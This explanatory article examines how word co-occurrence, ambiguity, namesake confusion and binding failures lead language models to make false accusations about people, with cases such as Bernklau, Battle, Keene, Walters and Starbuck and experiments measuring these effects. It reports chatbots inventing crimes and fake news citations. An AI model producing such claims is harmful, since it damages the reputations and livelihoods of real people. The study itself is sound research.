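# How word ambiguity and co-occurrence lead language models to make harmful claims about people

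## What are spurious associations, and how can they harm a person?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They learn from very large collections of text which words tend to follow others, and they use those patterns to write. Some of these patterns are spurious associations, statistical links that a model uses as if they showed a fact about a person when they do not. A model may then state fluently and confidently that someone committed a crime they had nothing to do with.

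A hypothetical court reporter, Maren Oldacre, has spent twenty years covering fraud and assault trials for a regional newspaper. In every article, her byline appears a few lines above the crimes. A prospective employer types her name into a chatbot, which responds, "Maren Oldacre is a convicted fraudster." Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) recounts how Microsoft's Copilot made similar false claims about a real German court reporter, Martin Bernklau.

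### Three routes to one false sentence

The error may come from an association the model learned in training. Oldacre's name appeared near words such as "fraud" and "guilty" in hundreds of articles, so even when the name appears on its own, the model gives crime words a higher probability than it would after another name.

The model may instead have confused two people or two meanings. A different Maren Oldacre, in another town, may have defrauded someone. Or the reporter's staff page may describe her as "charged with covering the county's fraud trials", where "charged with" means "given the job of", not "accused of".

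The model may also have misread a text it was given. Many chatbots run a web search before they answer. Suppose the search returns a single article, with Oldacre's byline, about a judge sentencing Peter Lund for defrauding eleven pensioners. The article makes clear who committed the fraud, but a model that fails to link Lund's actions to Lund could still attribute his conviction to Oldacre. Researchers call this a binding failure, because "binding" is their term for the internal linking of an entity to its attributes.

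These routes can overlap. The model learned about a namesake's conviction in training, and a strong learned link between Oldacre and fraud might make a binding failure more likely when the model reads the article. The routes are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. For example, removing Oldacre's articles from the training data would do little to stop the model from mishandling a search result.

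### Co-occurrence and ambiguity

Co-occurrence means that two words or names appear in the same text, whether a sentence or a whole article. A count of co-occurrences doesn't show who did what. For example, "Oldacre reported Lund's fraud" and "Lund reported Oldacre's fraud" contain the same words and add the same amount to every count. Language models also receive word order, so they can learn more than these counts, but it takes an experiment to show whether a given model has done so for a given name.

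The statistical side is simple. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on programs that sort texts into categories, defines a spurious correlation as a pairing of a label *y* with an attribute *a* for which, in the training data,

P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*)

This means that knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. Suppose fraud comes up in one article in 200 in the whole training collection, but in one in four of the articles that carry Oldacre's name. The probability rises fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.25. That figure is good evidence about what Oldacre writes about, but the association becomes spurious when a model uses it as evidence about what she has done. *UNMASK* also separates the correlations present in the data from those that the trained model relies on, which may be only some of them. So a researcher who counts articles can establish only that the link was in the data, not that the model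 relies on it.

Polysemy means that one word has several senses, such as "charged", or "black" for a colour and for a race. Linguists often keep the term for related senses, but *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) also applies it to unrelated ones, like the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. The broader definition is more useful for this subject. Polysemy is a property of words, whereas the similar-looking term "polysemanticity" means that a single neuron, one of the small computing units inside a model, responds to unrelated concepts.

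Namesakes are different people who share a name or have nearly the same one. They pose the same problem as polysemy, because the same word or name can refer to different things and a reader needs context to tell which is meant. Names are probably the worse case, because a dictionary lists the senses of "charge" but nobody keeps a list of everyone called Maren Oldacre. If one of them has a criminal record, there may well be more text about that person than about the others.

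### What makes an attribution harmful

A harmful attribution is a model output that ties a person to something discreditable without good grounds. One kind is a false accusation, an untrue and damaging statement of fact about an identifiable person, such as the sentence about Oldacre. Another is a stigmatising attribution, in which a model assigns someone a discreditable trait or risk because of the group that a name or label suggests. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) cites tests of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in which nearly a quarter of the outputs linked the word "Muslim" to "terrorist". That association can affect an individual when somebody uses such a model to sort job applications and one of the applicants is called Mohammed.

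Henderson and colleagues define defamation in US law as communicating to a third party, with a culpable state of mind, a false statement about someone that harms their reputation. Binns and Edwards note in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) that English law does not require intention, but under the UK's *Defamation Act 2013* a statement is defamatory only if its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A low score from a screening tool seems to fall outside both definitions because it states no fact about anyone.

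A chatbot's false claim can harm someone without reaching a court or a newspaper. *AI Gossip* (2025), a paper on how chatbots' claims about people can harm them, lists blacklisting, shame and stigma in addition to loss of reputation. An employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant and gets a damaging answer might hesitate to hire them, and the applicant may never learn why they were rejected. The harm is worse because false reports look like true ones. Henderson and colleagues point out that models include the details a real report would contain, such as made-up quotations attributed to reputable publications.

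### How a model produces a sentence about a person

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, but a rare surname may be split into several. "Oldacre", for example, might become "old" and "acre", which are ordinary words with their own associations.

Every token has a starting embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The starting embedding of "charged" is the same whether a person is charged with a duty or with a crime. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with a contextualised embedding, which represents the word as used at a particular point in a text. The model therefore has to distinguish the two senses while turning the starting embedding into the contextualised one.

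What lies between them is a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 80 in Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. At each token the model keeps a running internal state, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule for a standard layer, which in words is:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

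The state at a late layer is thus the starting embedding plus the sum of everything that the layers have contributed so far.

Attention moves information between tokens. At each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, at every token up to that point. A close match gives a token a large weight. The weights add up to one, and the model uses them to blend a third set of lists, the values, into the state at the current token. In "Oldacre reported that Lund had stolen the money", the state at "stolen" should include much more information from "Lund" than from "Oldacre". If the wrong name gets more weight, later layers receive the wrong information about who the thief is. The layer's other half, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes one token's state at a time. Barez and colleagues say it is often the part that retrieves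 facts.

A feature is a direction in this internal activity that represents a recognisable concept, such as fraud. The further the state lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if its activity predicts the concept and strengthening or suppressing that activity changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They warn that a direction that meets this standard may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept.

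The model converts the final state at the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. This process is called next-token prediction. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these computations, until the tokens that actually came next in the training text get high probabilities. Training therefore favors true continuations only to the extent that they are common. Henderson and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What was Person A accused of?" The most likely continuation is an accusation, so a model with no further training will tend to supply one. If Person A is a scholar of intellectual property, the accusation may well concern the kind of misconduct that the scholar writes about. Developers train chatbots further to follow instructions, and often to decline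 when they lack an answer, but chatbots still generate text by predicting the next token.

A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights. Retrieved text, usually from a web search, is added to the model's input when someone asks a question. This gives the model information beyond the associations it learned in training, but Henderson and colleagues note that such systems can still produce claims that appear in none of the retrieved sources, and that a citation beside such a claim may give it undeserved authority.

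### What would count as evidence

The false sentence about Oldacre looks the same whichever fault produced it, and any explanation the chatbot generates is just as doubtful. Finding the cause requires changing one thing and checking whether the accusation appears or disappears.

The most direct way to test whether a model learned an association in training is to change the training data. One could train matching models on datasets that differ only in how often Oldacre's name appears beside crimes, then check whether accusations increase with the pairings. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this type with 20,000 invented people, each of whom had six attributes, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, the researchers chose it at random. As they raised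 ρ and held everything else constant, the models gave confident false answers that followed the surname pattern and became less likely to answer "I don't know" about people absent from their training data.

That is causal evidence, though for something milder than an accusation. The models were small, and they linked surnames to harmless attributes rather than bylines to crimes. For large commercial models, Wang and colleagues had to use a proxy, the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the things in a question and those that mention the things in the model's answer. The models' confidence rose with the overlap, but this second result is a correlation because nobody had altered those models' training data.

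Testers can check for confused senses or namesakes by changing the input and leaving the model as it is. If "Maren Oldacre" brings up a fraud conviction and "Maren Oldacre, the court reporter" does not, a mix-up of namesakes becomes the better explanation. It isn't certain, because the added words have their own associations, which might have kept the conviction from coming up. Changing "charged with" to "assigned to" on the staff page is a cleaner test. Input tests can also help with the other two routes. If the chatbot still makes the accusation with web search off, it did not need a retrieved article to do so. If a tester puts a newly invented name in the byline and the model still attributes Lund's conviction to the reporter, stored knowledge about Oldacre cannot be the cause, and a binding failure is likely.

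Input tests show what an output depends on, but not how the model produced it. For binding in particular, changing the model's internal state while keeping the text fixed gives stronger evidence. One way to do this is activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal activity with activity from another input. If copying in activity from a text where Oldacre and Lund have swapped roles makes the model attribute the conviction to the other person, the copied part helps represent who was convicted.

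A cruder intervention is to hold some of the model's activity at its average. Ait Hou and Hwa did this in GPT-2 to neurons that respond to only one sense of an ambiguous word. Holding the neurons for one sense at their average raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, by 2.62 on sentences that used that sense and by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. Doing the same to the other sense's neurons had a smaller effect, raising perplexity by 0.55 on sentences that used their sense. So these neurons help GPT-2 tell the senses apart. Barez and colleagues caution that even a clean result like this can be incomplete, because an experimenter may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

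Testing a model by retraining it requires the training data and a great deal of computing power, and testing it by editing its internal activity requires the weights. Most chatbots that have generated accusations against real people are commercial services that give outsiders neither the data nor the weights, so the people accused can test them only by changing the input.

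## How have AI systems come to accuse real people falsely?

Public knowledge of false accusations by AI systems comes mostly from screenshots, complaints and a few court rulings. In several cases, readers can trace the false part of the accusation to a text about somebody else, but in others nobody has found such a text. The difference matters because a mix-up requires two things that can be confused, while a learned association requires text in which they appear together.

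### When two names become one

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran and aerospace educator. In 2023 he found that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was producing an AI-written summary that combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted of seditious conspiracy. Knowing Machines identifies the second man as one of the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

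Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these lawsuits closely, described the summary in *Large Libel Models*, a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview. The summary called Battle an aerospace expert and adjunct professor, then said that "Battle, however," had a terrorism conviction. The first statement was true of one man and the second of the other. Their first names differ only in the order of two letters, and the second statement omitted even that clue by using only the surname. Volokh points out that someone using an ordinary search engine might have seen separate stories about a Jeffery and a Jeffrey and realised they were different people.

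The false part almost certainly came from text about the other Battle, because his conviction is real and the charge is rare. Nothing suggests that the educator's own work had linked his name to terrorism. People also confuse the spellings of the two men's names. Akin's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023), a law firm's notice about the case, explains the mix-up but spells the plaintiff's name like the convicted man's.

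Battle sued Microsoft in federal court in Maryland in July 2023, asking for damages and permanent removal of the false information. The court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024. Arbitration is private, and no court has ruled on whether the summary was defamatory.

A dispute in Munich offers better evidence of how such a merger happens, because judges compared the output with the pages it cited. The claimants are two related publishing firms, so the case is not an example of a person being accused. In January 2026 somebody searched Google for the firms' online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with *Betrugsmasche*, a German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google displayed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary, above the results. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps and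 frequent changes of name. Six days later, another search produced a new overview that presented a different company's name as an alias of the shop. Both names combine a German word for a publisher with the number 24.

According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), the first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning never mentioned the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with that business, so the court treated the connection as Google's own statement. Google replied that customers had complained about the publishers too, on review sites and in forums, over undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. The judges held that such reviews did not prove the complaints true and contained no solid evidence of subscription traps or of a link to the other company. Still, the complaints about the publishers, and a search term that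 invited an answer about scams, may have made the publishers easier to confuse with a company facing worse complaints.

The May 2026 ruling is an interim injunction. The court held Google directly liable for most of the disputed statements and treated the alleged business link as untrue, based on a sworn statement that Google did not rebut. Google says it will appeal, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026).

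### When the wrong person in the story gets the blame

When the German court reporter Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, it described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler of widowed people. No one has identified a criminal who shares his name, but heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that the abuser, the escapee and the swindler were all defendants in cases he had covered. One answer gave Bernklau's age as 54, placed him in the Tübingen and Calw area and said he had "confessed in court, was ashamed and remorseful".

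Simon Thorne, the computing lecturer who wrote the article for Nieman Lab, attributes this to the co-occurrence of Bernklau's name with accounts of crime. That would explain why Copilot's answers were about crime, but it explains less well the confession and the remorse, which look like details of one defendant from one report. Copilot could also search the web, and it supplied Bernklau's address, telephone number and directions to his home. It may well have found his articles while answering and misread them. Thorne writes only that the articles were "presumably" in the training data, so his account is an inference from Copilot's output.

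A similar error in Sydney is harder to explain by years of bylines. In 2025 the *Sydney Morning Herald* gave a graphic designer the usual credit for illustrating a story about a historical child murder, after a politician had used parliamentary privilege to name the alleged killer. According to UTS, Google's AI summaries then presented the designer as the alleged murderer, and Google quickly corrected the error. If only that credit connected the designer with the crime, training can hardly have built up a strong association between them, and it seems much more likely that the system misread the article.

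Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because they could not identify a real person as the author of the statements. After a data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for a few days, then came back.

James Keene was more closely connected to the crime than a reporter would be. In the 1990s, while in prison for drug offences, he agreed to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and gather information for the FBI in return for early release. Apple TV dramatised the story in *Black Bird*. Keene alleges in his lawsuit that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews included the claim that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". A later version identified the crimes as the murders of three women. He also alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement.

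The amended complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), adds an example from June 2026: "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina." Hall is serving life without parole in the federal prison complex at Butner, and it is hard to see where that detail could have come from except text about him. But Hall was convicted only of a single kidnapping, so the three murders did not come from his court record. They may reflect reports of the killings he is suspected of.

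The claim could have come from an account of Keene's work for the FBI, which would naturally mention Hall and what became of him. In such a text, a sentence beginning "He is serving" would be true because "he" would refer to Hall. The same sentence becomes a false accusation in an answer about Keene. This is a conjecture from the wording, but it resembles what happened to Battle, where the false sentence also lacked the words that would have identified the right man.

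According to Bot Mutiny, the lawsuit also alleges that in July and September 2026 the overviews called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer", a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and a man sentenced to ten years over marijuana and weapons. Keene did go to prison for drug offences, but the complaint says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. If the complaint is right, these errors exaggerated Keene's own record and may have had nothing to do with Hall's.

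In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court for northern Illinois let part of the claim go forward (Reason, *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim*, 2026). Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Keene amended his complaint on 14 October. As of 15 October, Google had not answered it, and his allegations remained unproven.

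ChatGPT correctly connected Brian Hood with a real bribery scandal but described him as an offender when he was the whistleblower. Hood, an Australian who later became a mayor, had worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and told the authorities that people there were bribing foreign officials to win contracts for printing banknotes. He learned of ChatGPT's false claim from members of the public in early 2023.

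The likely source is ordinary news coverage, in which Hood's name and the word "bribery" appear together because he reported the bribery. ChatGPT might have learned only that the two were associated, or it might have stored a fuller account and mixed up the roles when it generated an answer. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot*, puts Hood first among the cases he examines. Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a legal notice in March 2023, but he dropped the matter the following year without going to court.

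### Accusations with no evident source

The same explanation does not cover the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. He gave it a link to the complaint, which that version of ChatGPT could not open. ChatGPT eventually produced a summary anyway, in which the foundation accused Walters of defrauding it and embezzling its money. Walters had never worked for the foundation and had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

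Nieman Lab suggests that the training text had linked Walters with the foundation because both promote gun rights. That might explain why his name came up, but not why the model accused him of embezzlement. The lawsuit the journalist asked about contained no such accusation, and nobody has pointed to another text that accuses Walters, or someone he could have been mistaken for, of it. A model asked to summarise a legal complaint it hasn't read can still generate the usual contents of one, such as a defendant, a position of trust and missing money.

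Walters sued OpenAI in 2023. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes and the journalist had not believed its answer. Nieman Lab also reports, incorrectly, that Walters won the case in 2023.

In 2023, ChatGPT also falsely named the law professor Jonathan Turley as a sexual harasser, in response to another law professor who was researching harassment by academics. Browning recounts that the answer described a trip to Alaska that never took place, placed Turley at a university where he had never taught and cited a *Washington Post* article that does not exist. Turley's profession may have helped to bring up his name, but the question was already about sexual harassment, much as the Munich search already included the word for "scam".

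Both men were public figures with a good deal written about them, but Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a private citizen in Norway. When he asked ChatGPT about himself in 2024, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb, the privacy organisation founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, searched newspaper archives for a crime that might explain the story and did not find one.

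The correct details make the whole answer seem to have a source. Some of them may have come from training data, which can contain personal information, but a few could also be lucky guesses, since a story about a Norwegian father has to give him some number of children and some home town. Either way, their accuracy is not evidence that the murder story had a source. In March 2025, noyb filed a regulatory complaint, rather than a defamation suit, with Norway's data protection authority. It argued that OpenAI had broken the EU rule that personal data must be accurate.

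Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, has made the most extensive set of allegations. His complaint against Google, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), says the company's AI products portrayed him as a child rapist, a serial sexual abuser and a shooter. The Delaware judge's opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), lists 22 statements from twelve dates between August and October 2025. One was that he had shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun, and others involved an ex-wife who does not exist.

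Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented its sources as well. According to Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google's AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed*, he said that it had named him as a person of interest in a 1991 murder, committed when he was two years old, and had supplied web addresses for news stories that turned out to be fake. He would have been about twelve in 2001, when he was supposedly convicted of assault, another claim on the judge's list. If his account is right, the citations did not lead to real articles. The Munich overview's citations were also misleading, but they led to real pages, and a reader who opened the law firm's warning could find the other company in it.

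Four of the 22 statements about Starbuck placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Months before Google's statements, he had sued Meta because its chatbot made the same false claim, in a case that The Volokh Conspiracy describes as settled. News coverage of that suit would have repeatedly mentioned him alongside the riot, so Google's system could have picked up the association from articles reporting that the claim was false. Another possibility is that both companies' models had learned to connect the riot with people of his politics. The judge's opinion does not establish whether either happened.

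The July 2026 ruling published by the Delaware Courts denies Google's motion to dismiss "in its entirety". It does not establish that Starbuck's allegations are true, because at that stage a Delaware judge assumes that the facts alleged in a complaint are correct and asks whether they could conceivably support a claim. However, Adams notes that Google has not argued that the statements about Starbuck were accurate.

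### Where the error arose, and how often it happens

ChatGPT had no general access to the web when it misdescribed Hood, so the error came from what the model had stored or how it turned that into an answer, not from a badly chosen search result. Walters's case is similar, except that the journalist also gave the model material to work with.

The false claims from Bing, Copilot and AI Overviews could have arisen at any of three stages, and the output would look the same in each case. A search for Jeffery Battle could have retrieved a page about the wrong man. It could also have retrieved accurate pages about both men, which the model then merged as it summarised them. Or the model might have merged the two men during training and added the conviction from stored knowledge, whatever the search returned.

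Citations give only limited help in tracing how a false claim arose. In Munich, they allowed the judges to establish that the linked pages did not contain the false connection, which rules out simple copying from those pages. The citations could not establish whether the model made the connection while summarising or already had it from training. LG München I describes the links as results that *may* be relevant to a part of the overview, so they are not necessarily a full record of the model's sources. The company's logs might show which pages the system retrieved and what text reached the model. Some of those records could come out if Keene's and Starbuck's lawsuits reach the exchange of evidence.

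How the cases are classified is uncertain for the same reason. Battle's looks like a merger of namesakes because the other Battle is easy to find. The story about Holmen has "no evident source", but a search may have missed one, such as a local newspaper that nobody has digitised or a piece of fiction.

The cases also can't show how common false accusations are. They became known because someone noticed them, often the person accused: Bernklau was checking how Copilot handled his articles, and Holmen had asked about himself. People who never look may never find out, and a single check can miss an accusation because answers change, as the two Munich overviews did within a week. Those who do find one may keep quiet to avoid spreading it. By mid-2026 Volokh had counted nine claims of this kind in US courts, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. That count covers only lawsuits, and two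 of the nine alleged that an AI system had mischaracterised real information, not that it had made something up.

Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many questions people asked about named individuals and what share of the answers were false. The court cases provide neither figure, though researchers have measured how often models merge people who share a name in controlled tests. Starbuck's complaint includes a count of the people who received false statements about him, 2,843,917, but that number came from Google's chatbot. Google calls it unreliable, and Adams accepted only that she could not rule it out at this early stage.

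## Does appearing together in training text make a model state false things about people?

Simon Thorne's explanation of why Copilot accused Martin Bernklau depends on something nobody has measured in his case: how much more often the reporter's name appeared with accounts of crime than chance would predict. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For two words *x* and *y*,

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*)) ]

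Here p(*x*) and p(*y*) are the shares of documents that contain each word, and p(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. If the words occur independently, the ratio is about 1 and the PMI is about 0. Each additional point of PMI means the words appear together twice as often, relative to chance.

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 name Maren Oldacre, the invented court reporter, 5,000 contain the word "abuse", and 400 contain both. If the name and the word appeared independently, we would expect 0.001 × 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5 documents with both. The actual count is 80 times that, so the PMI is log₂(80), or about 6.3.

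Oldacre's score would be the same whether she had abused someone, suffered abuse or written 400 reports of other people's trials. PMI also doesn't measure how much text a link is based on. If a graphic designer's name appears in only one of the million documents, as a picture credit beside a story about abuse, the designer's PMI with "abuse" is log₂(200), about 7.6. That is higher than the reporter's, even though a model would have only one document to learn the link from, instead of 400.

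For one older kind of language technology, PMI is close to being the whole story. Skip-gram with negative sampling, a popular way of making word embeddings, gives each word two lists of numbers, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Training adjusts the lists to tell real neighbours from randomly chosen ones, with *k* random pairs for every real pair. As *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) recounts, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that this training reaches its optimum when

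word list · neighbour list = PMI − log *k*

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. With *k* = 5, a pair that occurs 80 times more often than chance gets log(80/5), or log 16. Levy and Goldberg had to assume lists long enough to fit every PMI value exactly, but the 2019 paper reaches the same formula without that assumption. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) gives the formula in raw counts: how often the pair occurs, how often each word occurs, and how many pairs there are in all. Nothing in it distinguishes a reporter from a defendant. Embedding association tests look for the traces that such counts leave.

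### Why a language model can do better, and may not

Training rewards a chatbot's model, which processes words in order, for learning more than how often words appear together. For example, keeping track of who was on trial helps it predict what follows "The judge sentenced". But those counts are often enough to predict the next word.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained existing models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One version of the training text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The other stated facts indirectly. For example, it assigned a colour to each of several cities and then gave the capital's colour, so the right city appeared with the country no more often than the wrong ones did.

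After training on either text, the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3 answered simple questions perfectly. But after the plain text, the models were about as likely to continue "The capital city of Andoria is not" with "Copperton" as they were when the "not" was removed. They had learned that the words go together but little about how they are related. On questions that required combining two facts, LLaMA 3 scored 38.8% after the plain text and 92.5% after the indirect text. A version almost nine times larger did no better, scoring 35.0% and 91.2%.

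This is a concern for anyone whom newspapers have described as *not* guilty of something. However, the finding comes from a small amount of extra training, and a model's main training usually presents well-known facts in many more ways. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) followed models as they learned from speech addressed to children, and found that early progress tracked co-occurrence while later progress diverged from it. If the same holds for facts about people, those who appear in only a few similarly worded articles would be most at risk of false claims, because the model may never get past relying on co-occurrence for them.

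### Setting the pairings by hand

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to measure causation, not just correlation, without the expense of retraining models. They asked whether a model completing "Barack Obama was born in" gives the place that appears most often with Obama, perhaps Chicago, regardless of the word "born". They diagrammed everything they thought could influence the answer, then used standard statistical methods to separate the effect of co-occurrence from the rest. They found that co-occurrence had an effect in the 32 models they studied, though an influence missing from the diagram could distort the estimate.

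*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, a November 2025 study from Tsinghua University, avoids this difficulty because Wang and colleagues wrote the training data and set ρ, the strength of the link between surnames and attributes. At ρ = 0, surnames were unrelated to attributes, while at ρ = 0.9, a surname determined an attribute nine times out of ten. The models were trained on descriptions of about 10,000 of the 20,000 invented people, with 50 wordings for each person.

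To test whether software could catch the models' errors, the researchers changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training text. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of these made-up people, whose surnames still appeared in the training text.

The team then tried five kinds of detector. Some measured how uncertain the model was about its next word, one used the pattern of its attention, and another was a small classifier trained on the model's internal state. Several worked well when surnames predicted nothing about a person. At ρ = 0.9, most could no longer reliably separate answers about people in the training data from answers about people who were not in it. The same happened when they gave the invented biographies to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

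Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the failure. In their simplified setting, every example is labelled +1 or −1. In one region the label follows a pattern 99% of the time, and elsewhere both labels are equally likely. The average label in the patterned region therefore has a magnitude of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, the output of a learner that generalises well will approach that magnitude throughout the region as its training data grows, even for examples it has never seen. A detector that treats low confidence as the sign of a made-up answer will therefore miss made-up answers that fit the pattern. The proof concerns kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks, so it makes the experimental result less surprising but doesn't establish it for chatbots.

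A more direct remedy is refusal training, in which developers train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. The researchers tested this on 5,000 people who appeared in the model's training text and 5,000 strangers who did not, with the strangers' names chosen to match the others. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and also gave fewer correct answers about familiar people. Hardly any of those lost correct answers were replaced by false statements, because the models mostly answered "I don't know" instead. A strong surname pattern seems to make strangers and familiar people harder to tell apart, and the resulting false claims are mostly about strangers. Increasing the size of the models from 100 million to one billion parameters did not help.

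A second experiment linked attributes to the phrasing of questions instead of to surnames. Accuracy and refusals declined in much the same way, so the problem isn't limited to names.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to false accusations. A birthplace is a neutral fact, and guessing one from a name can be sensible. Elazar and colleagues note that a model that had never read where the physicist Enrico Fermi was born could reasonably guess Rome from his Italian name. But a surname is no basis for guessing that somebody is a thief. Developers also train commercial chatbots to be careful with accusations. That training might weaken the effect of co-occurrence, or it might fail where the association is strongest, as with the refusal training.

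The Tsinghua data also differs from Oldacre's case. The models learned from true statements about some people called, say, Petrov and extended them to other Petrovs. This closely resembles a stigmatising attribution, in which a name suggests a group and the group suggests a trait. Oldacre's problem is that her own name appears beside deeds that somebody else committed, and the invented biographies included nobody in that position.

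An experiment from September 2026 comes a little closer to her situation because it varied the training text about particular people. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. The researchers further trained three existing models on text in which one shared fact appeared more often with one person than with the other, increasing the imbalance in five steps. They then measured how far the models' preference between the two people shifted towards the one who had appeared more often with that fact.

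| Model | Shift with equal exposure | Shift at the greatest imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The figures are differences in log-probability, not rates of false answers. They vary a good deal between models, but all three moved in the predicted direction, and because the researchers controlled the exposure, the effect is causal. The facts were true of both people, so the models were learning which person to rank first when given a fact. An employer who asks a chatbot which local journalist was involved in an abuse case is likewise giving a fact and asking for a person.

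In a separate test, Tong and colleagues asked a model questions about real scientists. The link between a scientist and a key phrase was about as strong when the model answered correctly as when it answered wrongly. An error seems to require both a strong association and weaker opposing evidence. A high PMI between a name and a crime is therefore not enough to predict that a model will accuse the person of it.

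### Association or fame in commercial models

For their Wikipedia test of GPT-5 and other existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They put each one to the model ten times, took the most common answer and calculated its overlap with the question:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

In the million-document example, Oldacre and "abuse" would score 400/5,600, or about 0.07. The designer would score 1/5,000, or 0.0002, so this measure ranks the two people in the opposite order from PMI.

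The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by overlap. With more overlap, the models were more confident and repeated the same answer more often. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, two models whose internal workings the team could inspect, most detectors did barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap.

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right one. Adve's name had almost no overlap with either, at 0.0006 and 0.0002. If association caused this error, the association was with her profession rather than her name, as may have happened with Jonathan Turley.

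Fame could explain these correlations. Famous people and institutions appear in many articles, so they are mentioned alongside many other subjects, and a model might be more confident about whatever it has read most about. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tried to separate the effect of fame from the effect of appearing together. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. For each wrong answer, they compared the model's confidence with the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the answer and the subject of the question, while holding the popularity of each constant.

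For films and songs, a link with co-occurrence remained, so fame does not account for the whole pattern. In GPT-3.5, an older ChatGPT model, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, where 1 would mean a perfect match in rank. In the other five models, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. For basketball players, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative, perhaps because players and their birthplaces seldom appear together.

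Their figures give less support to the idea that co-occurrence leads a model to give the wrong answer. Only 20% to 40% of wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. When ChatGPT named the wrong director, the median number of articles mentioning both that director and the film was 2, compared with 5 for the correct director. Co-occurrence seems to better explain why a model is sure of a false answer than why it gave that answer.

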